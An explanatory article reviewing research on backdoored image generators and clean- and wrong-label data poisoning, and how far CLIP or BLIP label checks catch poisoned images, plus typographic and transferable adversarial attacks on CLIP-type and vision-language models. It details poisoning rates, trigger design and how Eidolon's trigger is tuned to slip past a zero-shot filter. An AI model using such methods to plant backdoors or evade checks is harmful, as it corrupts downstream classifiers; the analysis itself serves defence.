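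A more accurate classifier wouldn't catch these images. Even a perfect one would accept every image of a dog labelled "dog", including the 200 with the trigger. Visual question answering has the same limit, because a model asked whether the image shows a dog would correctly answer yes.

A less accurate classifier will reject some of the poisoned images by accident, but it will reject ordinary dog pictures too. If it rejects 36% of all correctly labelled images, as CLIP did in one of the CIFAR-100 tests, it leaves 128 dog pictures with the trigger and 512 without it. The trigger is still in 20% of the dog pictures and in no other pictures.

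### Compromised generators with correct labels

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant such a correlation without touching the user's data. The attacker publishes a compromised image generator, and the user prompts it with ordinary class names. The generator draws what the user asked for, but its pictures of the target class also contain the trigger. When the user trains a classifier on these pictures, the classifier acquires the backdoor.

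In the main experiment, the researchers trained generators from scratch on CIFAR-10, with the trigger in every training image of the target class. They then trained a downstream classifier on equal numbers of generated and real images, so about 5% of its training images were generated images of the target class. Across five triggers, the attack success rate ranged from 63.3% to 99.6%. When only half of the target-class images used to train the generator contained the trigger, the rate ranged from 14.1% to 76.3%.

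The generator preserved simple triggers better than fine-grained ones. One simple trigger had an attack success rate of 96.8% when the researchers put it directly into real training images, and 99.6% after it passed through the generator. For a more detailed trigger, the rate fell from 98.8% to 63.3%.

The user would see no problem in the classifier's ordinary accuracy. In the experiment where every target-class image contained the trigger, the backdoored classifiers reached 94.1% to 94.4%, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained on clean real images alone. The compromised generator therefore improved the classifier's ordinary accuracy, as the user wanted.

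Few users train a generator from scratch, so the results for Stable Diffusion matter more in practice. Plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of only 2.5% in one setting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training makes it resist new fine details, and that its compression and denoising steps blur the trigger. Changing the trigger and the fine-tuning procedure raised the ASR to 46.5%, and a simpler trigger raised it to 63.7%. Generators trained from scratch on similar images reached 51.6% and 66.8% respectively.

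The 2.5% therefore comes from an unmodified method and shouldn't reassure anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model. However, the researchers used slightly stronger triggers when testing the fine-tuned models than when poisoning them, so the final figures might be lower if the trigger strength were the same.

An intermediate result from Lu and colleagues resembles the comparison of the two invented datasets. The target class was "golf ball", but in one version of the fine-tuning, the trigger also leaked into pictures of other classes, and the ASR was 0.2%. When they suppressed the leakage, the ASR rose to 46.5%. The leaky version also produced much worse images, which may have contributed to the difference, but a backdoor that depends on correlation should weaken when the trigger appears in every class.

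Another experiment suggests that CLIP's image vector carries information about the trigger, even though a label check does not reveal it. Like He and colleagues, Lu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 60.3% with one trigger and 64.5% with another. The classifier's only input is CLIP's image vector, so the trigger must have changed that vector.

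A label check uses the same vector but keeps only its similarity to the class texts. Let v be the vector of a dog picture, d the change that the trigger makes to it, and t_k the text vector for class k, with v and t_k of length one. The new cosine is

s_k = (v + d) · t_k / |v + d|

If d is at right angles to all the class texts, d · t_k is zero for every class. Adding d therefore divides every cosine by the same number, |v + d|, and the top class stays the same. CLIP's vectors have several hundred dimensions, so with ten classes many directions meet this condition. A real trigger is unlikely to meet it exactly. But the top-class rule responds only to changes that favour one class text over another, whereas a trained classifier can learn to use any direction that separates images with the trigger from the rest.

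Lu and colleagues tested two defences that examine the trained classifier, and neither stopped the attack. They did not test a label check. Their images should pass one because the labels are correct, but this is an inference. There is a direct measurement for Eidolon, another backdoored generator.

### Triggers that people cannot see

Correctly labelled poisoned images can also get past a person who inspects them. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied small photograph datasets enlarged with four generated variations of each real image. Their attack, InvLBA, invisibly alters some of the generated images in one class without changing their labels. The altered images made up 20% of the training images in that class.

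The 46.43% average improvement in ASR reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Across six datasets, InvLBA had an average ASR of 71.74%, nearly three times the best earlier method's 25.31%. The earlier method's figure comes from poisoning real photographs. When the researchers applied that method to generated images, its average fell to 18.35%, so the gap on generated images is about 53 points.

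The attack success rate varied widely between datasets. It was 98.3% on a small sample of CIFAR-10, but 39.9% on a dataset with 196 types of car. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the number of classes. On average, accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

To test whether people could spot the changes, the researchers showed 20 participants groups of five images, one of them poisoned, and told them beforehand what triggers typically look like. The participants chose the wrong image 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing. Inspecting a sample of accepted images would therefore not reveal this trigger.

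A label check might reject some of these images because, according to Xiang and colleagues, a trigger works better when it makes the image harder for an unpoisoned classifier to recognise. They measured the probability that such a classifier assigns to the correct class after the trigger is added. For InvLBA, the average was 0.38 on ten ImageNet classes and 0.23 on pets, compared with 0.45 and 0.30 for an existing method on generated images.

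A classifier that gives the right label a probability of 0.23 will reject many images under a strict threshold. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a CLIP check, because CLIP may react differently from the classifier in the experiment. The comparison also has no figures for the same images without the trigger, so it doesn't show how far the trigger lowered the probability. A user would have trouble interpreting such rejections, because the images would show the right class and look like the false alarms that every label check produces.

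### When the compromised generator also draws the wrong object

Some backdoored generators also produce wrong labels, which the check could catch. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an attack that affects a fraction of the images in one class. Only one version keeps the labels correct. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for downstream classifiers on CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets, GTSRB and CALISA. In each pair, the left figure is for a slow method of sampling images from the generator, and the right figure is for a faster method that the researchers consider more typical of practical use.

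| What the user may get for the affected class | Label | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CALISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requested class, with the trigger | right | 96.5% / 49.2% | 28.4% / 17.6% | 64.4% / 28.6% |
| One particular other class, with the trigger | wrong | 90.6% / 69.7% | 80.3% / 98.5% | 100% / 53.8% |
| Any other class, with the trigger | wrong | 95.0% / 69.4% | 98.5% / 79.0% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

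Classifiers trained on images from clean generators had rates between 0.7% and 11.6% on the same test, so the lowest figure in the table is well above that range.

The attack on traffic signs was much weaker when the labels were correct, probably because a classifier can learn to recognise a correctly labelled stop sign from the sign itself and relies little on the trigger. If the picture shows a different sign, the trigger is the only consistent clue to the label. Xiang and colleagues describe the same problem in early research on correct-label poisoning, where just adding a fixed trigger to images of the target class did not work well.

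This is an argument for running a label check even though it cannot detect correct-label poisoning. An attacker who expects the check has to keep the labels correct, which on GTSRB would reduce the ASR from between 79% and 98.5% to below 30%. On CIFAR-10 with slow sampling, however, the version with correct labels was the most effective of the three.

The check would also have to be thorough, because a few wrong images can be enough for the attack to succeed. On CALISA, when the generator substituted one particular sign for another, only 2.7% of the slowly sampled images in the affected class contained the trigger. Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 40 classes, so roughly 27 images out of 40,000 produced an ASR of 100%. If a check caught 63% of them, as the ResNet-50 did with real ImageNet errors, about ten would remain. The researchers did not test whether ten would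 be enough.

In the version with correct labels, between 9% and 13% of the images in the affected class contained the trigger, a conspicuous coloured square that the researchers chose because they could count it automatically. They say that people who inspect the images may not become suspicious, since the labels are right. This seems too optimistic when the trigger is a bright square in the middle of the picture, but the researchers note that a real attacker could use something subtler.

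### How wrong labels turn into right ones

A generator trained on mislabelled images with a trigger can produce correctly labelled images that also contain the trigger. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on ten ImageNet classes. They poisoned 10% of the training set by adding a trigger to images from classes other than garbage truck and relabelling them "garbage truck". None of the images of real garbage trucks had the trigger.

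The researchers then generated 1,000 images with the prompt "A photo of a garbage truck" and used a separately trained ResNet-50 to sort them.

| Generated image | Share | Result of a perfect label check |
|---|---|---|
| Something else, with the trigger | 54.0% | reject |
| Something else, without the trigger | 0.5% | reject |
| A garbage truck with the trigger | 19.4% | accept |
| A garbage truck without the trigger | 26.1% | accept |

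The generator had combined a real garbage truck with the trigger, although the two never occurred together in its training images. A perfect label check would remove 545 of the 1,000 images and keep 455, including 194 that contain the trigger but are correctly labelled. The share of images with the trigger would fall from 73% to 43%.

The generated images contained the trigger more often than the training images did, which Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. The increase is smaller than it looks when 73% is compared with the poisoning rate of 10%, because roughly half of the training images labelled "garbage truck" already had the trigger. In a dataset with ten classes of similar size, 10% of the images is about as many as one class contains.

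Which kind of poisoned image was more common depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, most of the generated images with the trigger showed a garbage truck. Images with the trigger that showed something else made up 33.8% of the output at a 5% rate and 54% at 10%. On Caltech15, a set of 15 object classes, these shares were 52.8% and 69.6%. Pan and Yao call this "More Poison, More Mismatch" in *Data Poison Diffusion Models*, a slide presentation of the research.

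A label check would therefore give a much clearer warning of heavy poisoning than of light poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 10%, more than half of the garbage trucks would fail. The overall pass rate would partly hide this, because only about 5% of the whole dataset would fail if the other nine classes were perfect. At a rate of 1%, most of the images with the trigger would pass.

It is less clear whether those matching images are dangerous. Pan and colleagues argue that they do little harm because their content agrees with their label, and suggest that passing a lightly poisoned dataset through a generator could serve as a defence. To test this, they trained classifiers on the generated images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 2% in three of four experiments. Classifiers trained directly on the poisoned real images had ASRs between 65% and 96%.

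In the remaining experiment, on Caltech15 with a different trigger, the ASR was still 47.7%. Lu and colleagues also show that correctly labelled images with a trigger can create a strong backdoor when the trigger is frequent enough in the target class. The low rates in the other three experiments probably reflect weak or infrequent triggers, so a correct label alone is not a reason to treat such images as safe.

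### Backdoors made only by changing labels

An attacker can also leave every image unaltered and change only the labels. This reverses correct-label poisoning and leaves wrong labels for the check to find. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies a dishonest annotator who labels real photographs. The annotator picks images that share a natural feature unrelated to their class, such as a background colour, and gives them all the target class's label. The feature then acts as the trigger.

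The attack needed very few false labels. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 98.5% with only 0.1% of the training images poisoned (50 of 50,000). On CIFAR-100, it was 45.9% at the same poisoning rate and 92.1% at 0.5%. At rates up to 0.5%, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so the user would have little reason to suspect the labels.

Xu and colleagues tried to find the false labels with CleanLab, a common tool for detecting labelling errors. CleanLab uses a model trained on the dataset itself and flags labels that the model gives a low probability. This works for random errors, which are hard to learn. But the false labels in this attack followed a consistent pattern, so the model learned them and gave them high probabilities.

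A zero-shot classifier has not been trained on these labels, so it should not repeat the mistake. Xu and colleagues did not report testing one, but the approach looks promising. Because the shared feature has nothing to do with the class, the false labels should resemble the random errors in CIFAR-100, of which a CLIP check caught 99.6%. At that rate, it would most likely catch all 50 false labels. If it caught only 63%, as the ResNet-50 did with real ImageNet errors, 18 or 19 would remain, and it is not known whether so few could still plant the backdoor.

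Even a check that rejects every poisoned image might not alert the user to the attack. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the good images, the 50 poisoned photographs are mixed in with about 2,500 harmless ones. Deleting all the rejected images removes the poisoned ones, but the dishonest annotator can still label the next batch. To notice the pattern, the user would have to sort the rejected images by label and look for a group with the same background.

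## What happened when the check was tested against a backdoored generator?

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Eidolon. When a user asks a compromised image generator for one class, such as cats, it sometimes draws another, such as dogs, and adds a trigger that makes a checking model accept the requested label. In the researchers' test, 97.22% of these mislabeled images passed the check, compared with only 0.50% when the trigger was an ordinary one.

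### Four tests for a spreading backdoor

Al Nahian and colleagues consider a user who has few labelled photographs and downloads a text-to-image model from a third party to make more. As in the attack by Lu and colleagues, the attacker alters this model before publishing it and does nothing afterwards. Many people can download the same generator, and each may train several classifiers on its output. The researchers call the result a backdoor pandemic and argue that an attack must pass four tests to cause one. Papernotes, a website with unofficial summaries of research papers, lists them:

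- Clean data quality: as long as nothing activates the backdoor, the generator must produce good training images.
- Trigger consistency: when something does activate it, the images must all contain much the same trigger, show a different class and end up under the target class's label.
- Label correctness: the images with the trigger must pass a label check that the user runs with a zero-shot classifier.
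- Passive infection: a classifier trained on the images in the normal way must learn the backdoor without further help from the attacker.

Label correctness is the only one of the four that assumes the user does anything to protect the dataset. The name is misleading because the labels in Eidolon are wrong, and the attack only has to make them look right.

Certain words in a prompt activate the generator's backdoor, and users may write them without knowing what they do. For example, someone who wants a cat gets a picture of a dog that contains the trigger and saves it under "cat". This is wrong-label poisoning, although nobody has edited a label. The researchers chose the trigger so that a public OpenCLIP model would classify the picture as the target class.

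Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The downstream classifiers learned from 8% of the real training images, which is 4,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 8,000 for TinyImageNet. Their training data also included 10,000 generated images for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for each of the other two datasets. By default, 5% of the generated images contained the trigger.

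The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% for all twelve types of classifier, and usually above 95%. These figures are medians over ten samples of the trigger, because the generator draws it slightly differently each time. The generated images also made the classifiers more accurate on ordinary photographs, which would give a user with so few real images good reason to keep using the generator. ResNet-44's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.2% to 51.3% on CIFAR-100.

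Images generated without the trigger gave little sign that anything was wrong. For 100 prompts about dogs, CLIP scores averaged 0.308 for the compromised generator and 0.313 for the original. A label check on a batch of images from ordinary prompts would therefore probably return normal results.

Al Nahian and colleagues say that only Eidolon passes all four tests. On CIFAR-10, five earlier attacks on image generators had attack success rates between 0% and 12.9%, compared with 99.66% for Eidolon. But the earlier attacks were designed to spoil or replace the generator's pictures, not to reach downstream classifiers. The comparison shows that a backdoor in a generator does not spread to those classifiers by itself, but it is weak evidence of how Eidolon would compare with another attack built for that purpose.

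### How many images passed

The researchers asked BLIP, a vision-language model, whether each triggered image contained the object on its label. They called this the visual question answering (VQA) rule. For three of the four triggers they tried, they also reported the attack success rate (ASR) of a ResNet-20 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 images filtered this way. The paper's supplement gives the results.

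| Trigger | Triggered images that passed | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 0.50% | 3.36% |
| Optimised, but poorly reproduced by the generator | 0.60% | 3.50% |
| Optimised with a smaller CLIP model from OpenAI | 34.80% | not reported |
| Optimised with OpenCLIP (the full attack) | 97.22% | 99.76% |

In the first row, BLIP rejected 99.5% of the wrongly labelled images with an ordinary trigger, so it was not simply answering yes to every question. CLIP caught about the same share of the random labelling errors studied by Wei and colleagues. If an attacker has not planned for a label check, the check will remove almost all of the poisoned images.

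An ASR of 3.36% is also close to what a classifier without a backdoor might score. The tested classifier labeled 83.1% of ordinary test images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 1.9% of images from other classes to the target class even without a backdoor. The rate would be higher for a class that is easily confused with another, such as cats with dogs.

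The supplement does not give the attack success rate for the ordinary trigger without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the check. The ordinary trigger might have produced a weak backdoor even if every image had passed, as plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion did for Lu and colleagues. Training a classifier on the unfiltered images would have shown how much the check contributed.

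The BLIP filter made no visible difference to the full attack. It removed fewer than 3% of the triggered images, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.66% without the filter and 99.76% with it, a gap too small to mean anything.

The second row shows that the attack is not easy to carry out. This version did hardly better than the ordinary trigger. A trigger that fools a classifier when pasted onto a picture may still fail when a generator has to redraw it.

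Al Nahian and colleagues conclude from the two CLIP-guided triggers that more capable guide models produce triggered images that are better at getting past the filter. This is plausible, but they compared only two models, and the OpenCLIP model is much larger and was also trained on different data. Either difference could explain why one trigger transferred to BLIP so much better than the other. Separating the two explanations would require several models of different sizes trained on the same data, which OpenCLIP's published family could supply.

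### What is left after filtering

Suppose a synthetic dataset has 10,000 images and 500 of them contain the trigger, which matches the default rate of 5%. Of those 500, the check would pass about 3 with the ordinary trigger, 174 with the trigger guided by the smaller CLIP model, and 486 with the full attack.

The check removed two thirds of the poisoned images, but the remaining third may be enough to backdoor a classifier. In a separate experiment, Al Nahian and colleagues varied how often the trigger appeared among 10,000 generated images and trained a ResNet-20 on each version.

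| Share of images with the trigger | Number in 10,000 | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 50.26% | 83.06% |
| 1% | 100 | 83.53% | 83.25% |
| 2% | 200 | 94.21% | 83.00% |
| 5% | 500 | 99.66% | 82.85% |

If the check rejects no good images, the 174 poisoned images that pass make up 1.8% of the remaining 9,674. Interpolating between the results for 1% and 2% poisoning gives an ASR of roughly 90%. Catching 65% of the poisoned images would therefore have reduced the ASR by only about ten percentage points.

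The 90% is an estimate, because the supplement reports no ASR for the trigger guided by the smaller model. It assumes that this trigger is as easy for a classifier to learn as the one in the table, and that the images that pass are typical of the 500. They may not be typical, since BLIP may accept the images in which the trigger came out most clearly, and those could be the most effective for training.

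False alarms would make things worse for the user. At the 36% rate at which CLIP rejected correctly labelled images on CIFAR-100, the check would also discard 3,420 of the 9,500 good images, so the 174 surviving images with the trigger would make up 2.8% of the dataset instead of 1.8%. The smaller dataset might weaken the backdoor a little, but discarding many good images can leave the trigger more concentrated than the number of removed images suggests.

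According to the table, a check must reject about 452 of the 500 images with the trigger, or 90%, to bring them down to 0.5% of the remaining images. The ASR would still be about 50%, which is a serious fault in most applications. The supplement has no results for rates below 0.5%, so it doesn't show where the backdoor stops working. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes between the table's rows.

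The supplement says the classifiers in this experiment learned from 4% of the real labels, while the other experiments used 8%. The "4%" may be a mistake for 4,000 images, because the ASR and accuracy in the 5% row are identical to those that Papernotes lists for the main experiment. If 4% is correct, the classifiers in the table had half as much clean real data to learn from, and the ASRs at low rates could be somewhat higher than they would be in the main setting.

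The rates also depend on how users write prompts. The researchers inserted the activating words at regular intervals and did not measure how often people write them. A user who generates every image from one fixed template without these words should get no triggered images. Someone who has a language model write thousands of varied prompts has less control over the wording, and the rate in that case can't be inferred from the 5% in the experiments.

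### BLIP is not OpenCLIP

The 97.22% is the BLIP result, not the pass rate of an OpenCLIP check. OpenCLIP helped choose the trigger, and BLIP then checked the images' labels. Papernotes also reports the BLIP result as the outcome of the label-correctness test. The supplement gives no pass rate for a check that compares CLIP scores.

BLIP was in one respect the harder test for the attack, because the trigger was fitted to a different model, but it still worked. An attacker therefore may not need to know which model the user will run, at least if models share the weaknesses that let such images through. A user who checked with the same OpenCLIP model that guided the trigger would probably see a high pass rate too. This isn't certain, because the generator redraws the trigger in every image and much can be lost in the process, as with the version that it reproduced poorly.

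BLIP's question was in one way more lenient than a CLIP check with the top-class rule, which would require "cat" to score higher than "dog" on a picture of a dog. A trigger could make BLIP say that there is a cat without making the cat more prominent than the dog. OpenCLIP models other than the one that guided the trigger might therefore reject many of these images. The researchers scored some generated images with OpenAI's smaller CLIP model, but those were ordinary dog pictures without the trigger.

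The supplement also doesn't report how often BLIP accepts correctly labelled images from the same generator. If it accepts 97% of correctly labelled cats, the triggered dogs pass as often as the cats do. If it accepts only 90%, the triggered images pass more often than genuine ones, and an unusually high pass rate in one class might be a warning sign. This figure would also show how many good images the check rejects.

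### How precise is 97.22%?

According to the supplement, the researchers questioned BLIP about 180 triggered images. The reported rate matches 175 of those 180 images, or 97.22%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so between about 470 and 494 of the 500 triggered images in the example would pass. This uncertainty makes no practical difference to the user, because even at the lower end almost every poisoned image stays in the dataset.

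The other pass rates do not fit a sample of 180 images. One image in 180 is 0.56%, so neither 0.50% nor 0.60% is possible, and 34.80% falls between the rates for 62 and 63 images. All three would fit a sample of 1,000, with 5, 6 and 348 images passing, but they could also be averages over several runs. The supplement mentions no second sample size.

This matters most for the 34.80%. If it comes from about 180 images, the interval is roughly 28% to 42%, and between 140 and 210 of the 500 poisoned images would pass the check. Even 140 would be about 1.5% of the remaining dataset, and the trigger-rate table suggests an ASR above 83% at that rate. So the estimate that the backdoor would still work does not depend on the exact sample size.

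These intervals account only for random variation in which images were sampled, not for differences between triggers or target classes. The researchers varied the target class in one CIFAR-10 experiment and found ASRs between 97.91% and 99.87%, but they didn't report pass rates, which could differ by class if BLIP is easier to fool about cats than about trucks, for example.

### Would a person notice?

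According to the supplement, the triggered images keep visible features of the class they actually show. One row of its examples contains triggered pictures of other classes, all labelled "cat". A person who opened the "cat" folder would probably see the mismatch at once. The invisible triggers used by Xiang and colleagues gave people no such clue.

How quickly a person would find a poisoned image depends on what the 5% refers to. If it is a share of the whole dataset, as in the example above, then 500 of the 10,000 images are poisoned, all labelled "cat". With ten classes of equal size, half of the images in the "cat" folder would show something else. A person who looked at ten images from that folder would miss the problem about once in a thousand times.

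The supplement also describes the rate as the probability that the activating words appear in a prompt, but it does not specify whether this means all prompts or only those for the target class. If it means only those for the target class, there would be 50 poisoned images rather than 500, and only 5% of the "cat" folder would be wrong. Looking at ten images would then reveal at least one wrong picture 40% of the time, and looking at 50 would reveal one 92% of the time. The estimate of a 90% ASR would stay the same, because the table and the example would both use the same meaning of the rate. Under either meaning, spending a few minutes looking at images from each class would be a much better defence against this attack than the BLIP filter was.

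The supplement reports no such inspection. A user who expects some labelling errors might also dismiss the dogs they find as ordinary mistakes, delete them, and keep the rest. The trigger would then remain in every picture they had not looked at.

Asking BLIP about other classes might also expose the images. The researchers asked only about the class on the label. If the user also asked whether a picture of a dog labelled "cat" contains a dog, an accurate model would answer yes, and a picture that seems to contain two classes could go to a person for review. With ten classes this takes ten questions per image, which is feasible for 10,000 images, but with the 200 classes of TinyImageNet it takes two million questions. The supplement does not report trying this. The extra questions would not help if the trigger keeps BLIP from detecting the dog as well as making it detect a cat.

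### Small pictures and a single team

The images in all three datasets are very small. They measure 32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 64 by 64 in TinyImageNet, while Stable Diffusion normally produces images several hundred pixels wide. At these small sizes, a downstream classifier gets little detail of the animal, and a strong pattern may be easier to learn than at full size. Papernotes also lists this as a limitation and states that tasks such as high-resolution object detection remain untested.

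The classifiers also had little real data. On TinyImageNet, one classified only 23.7% of ordinary images correctly, even with the generated data. A user with more trusted photographs would train a better classifier, and the poisoned images would be a smaller share of its training data. On CIFAR-100, with the amount of real data fixed, the ASR rose from 88.7% with 5,000 generated images to 94.7% with 20,000. This suggests that the ratio of generated to real data affects the ASR, although the effect in that range was modest.

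The highest ASRs on the larger datasets apply only to the nine classes whose images had appeared under the false label. When the researchers tested images from all classes of CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 95–98% to 69–91%, depending on the classifier. On TinyImageNet it stayed above 92%. The classifiers had therefore learned to respond to the trigger even on classes it had never appeared with in training.

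Newer generators were vulnerable in the researchers' few tests. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an ASR of 97.4% on CIFAR-10. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, had an ASR of 91.3% in a test with birds labelled as cats, and some of its images were grainy or had unnaturally sharp edges. The supplement has no pass rates for either model, so it is unclear whether their triggered images would get past BLIP as easily.

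The team that designed the attack also defined the tests it had to pass and made all of these measurements. Two other groups, Lu and colleagues and Aiken and colleagues, independently found that a compromised generator can pass a backdoor to classifiers, which makes that part of the result more credible. But they used their own attacks, so their results do not confirm the 97.22%. Al Nahian and colleagues have published their code, so another group could use it to run the same images through several OpenCLIP models and show the images to people.

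## Why can a classifier see a class that is not there?

Eidolon fitted its trigger to one model, and a different model then accepted most of its dog images as cats. Vision-language models also make such mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A written word, a faint pattern or a typical background can raise the score of a class that the picture does not show, and if the score rises far enough, a label check accepts the wrong label.

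### Words in the picture

The web captions that CLIP learned from often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so recognizing written words helped CLIP match captions to pictures. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, published in 2021, examined individual neurons in one of CLIP's image encoders. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and "$$$", and CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank when the picture contained dollar signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note on it that said "iPod".

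CLIP may have chosen "iPod" without mistaking the fruit for a music player, because it had to pick one text from a list that probably did not include "an apple with a note that says iPod". A label check uses only the scores, so the wrong label passes either way.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made two more versions of every photograph, one with the writing covered and one with the same word typed in digitally. Each model then had to choose between the object and the word. The table shows how often some of the models chose the object.

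| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
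| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

SigLIP is similar to CLIP but has a different training objective. The last four models answer questions in words, and newer versions of the two commercial ones have since appeared. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, handwriting reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and typed words by 36. Accuracy fell further when the notes were larger. Large CLIP-type models were no less vulnerable than small ones.

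These figures apply directly to a label check with two classes. If a photograph of a clock contains the word "taxi" and is labeled "taxi", the label passes whenever the model picks "taxi" over "clock". For handwritten words, that would happen about 60% of the time with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 25% with the smaller OpenCLIP model and 3% with GPT-4o. With a longer class list, the model would sometimes pick a third class instead.

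Visual question answering can have the same weakness, because many of the models used for it process the image with a CLIP encoder. The LLaVA models in the table use a higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which on its own chose the object in only 33.9% of the photographs with handwriting. The larger LLaVA did much better than the smaller one with the same encoder, so a stronger language model seems to compensate. But size alone does not prevent these errors, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%.

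Training data made a large difference, and filtering it with CLIP seems to pass the weakness on to the model trained on it. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture trained on different versions of CommonPool, a collection of web images. The model trained on the unfiltered version chose the object over the handwritten word 88.7% of the time. The model trained on a version filtered by the CLIP score from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did so 71.2% of the time. Two other filters, which selected texts or images related to ImageNet classes, gave 91.8% and 91.0%, so a smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the drop. A CLIP filter probably keeps more of the images that contain their own caption, because CLIP scores them as especially close matches to that caption. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, which also went through a CLIP filter, scored 69.2%.

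In synthetic datasets, this problem can arise without an attacker. Image generators add lettering to signs, packaging and posters, and they are likely to write the class name because it is in the prompt. A request for a pizza might produce a closed box with "PIZZA" on the lid. The label is then wrong for a classifier that should recognise pizzas, but the lettering helps the image pass the check. Other words are more likely to make the check flag a correct label, for example when a dog sits beside a sign that names another class.

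### Covering the text, or ignoring it

With the writing covered, every model in the table chose the object more than 98% of the time. This is close to a best case for masking, because each note was a single patch of colour that the researchers could paint over. Software that detects text will miss some words, and some words belong to the object, as on a stop sign. A user can instead classify each image twice, with and without its text, and look at the images whose result changes.

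Another approach makes the classifier itself worse at reading. A vision transformer (the "ViT" in model names) divides the picture into patches, and its attention heads gather information from them into a summary vector. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that information about objects builds up gradually through the layers of OpenCLIP models, while information about written words appears abruptly in the second half. A few heads there attend mainly to text.

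Switching off up to about a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy by as much as 22 percentage points on ImageNet photographs with misleading words, and reduced it by less than one point on ordinary ones. Accuracy fell slightly more in a few other cases. One model lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food, perhaps because the writing on a fuselage or a menu helps identify what is in the picture.

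Later methods give larger gains. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of images with misleading text, while ordinary accuracy falls by at most 1%. The method finds the text-reading heads without labelled images. One version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with images without text, so the model is unaltered for most ordinary pictures. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also reports a drop in ordinary accuracy of less than 1%, and finds that its five modified models gave the written word as the label much less often.

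These modified models work well for checking labels, because the task rarely requires reading text in the image. The exceptions are classes partly defined by writing, such as traffic signs or brands of packaged food.

### Small changes that add up

A wrong label can also pass because of changes to the image that mean nothing to a person. As the dog and cat example showed, a few hundredths in cosine can decide the top class. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a tiny change to any one of them moves the gap between "cat" and "dog" by 0.0000002. If all the values change at random, the effects mostly cancel out and the total is typically below 0.0001, but if every change moves the gap in the same direction, the total is 0.03, which is enough to reverse a close result.

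This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary noise but fail on adversarial changes, which are much weaker but calculated to mislead it. Calculating these changes requires access to a model, but they often transfer, meaning that they also work on other models. Models trained on similar data to match images with captions come to rely on many of the same features, including some that people do not notice.

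In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) measured transfer with patterns, adding each one unchanged to every image in eight datasets. A pattern could alter each colour value by at most 12 of 255 steps, or just under 5% of the range. They tested the patterns on nine CLIP-type encoders that had not been used to make them and had different architectures and training data.

The most effective pattern removed 75.6% of the encoders' accuracy on average, so a model that had been right 80% of the time would drop to about 20%. The loss ranged from 57.1% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, to 97.8% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier method averaged 51.6%.

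A change that only causes errors is mostly a nuisance for a label check, because it makes good images fail. For a wrong label to be accepted, the error has to favour that label. Huang and colleagues also made patterns for causing such errors, each designed to move every image towards a text chosen in advance. On average, 80.4% of the images ended up closest to the chosen text. The rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 but 57.2% on ImageNet and 54.5% on a set of car models. They added the chosen text to each dataset's class list as an extra option, so the rates might differ for a target that is already one of the classes.

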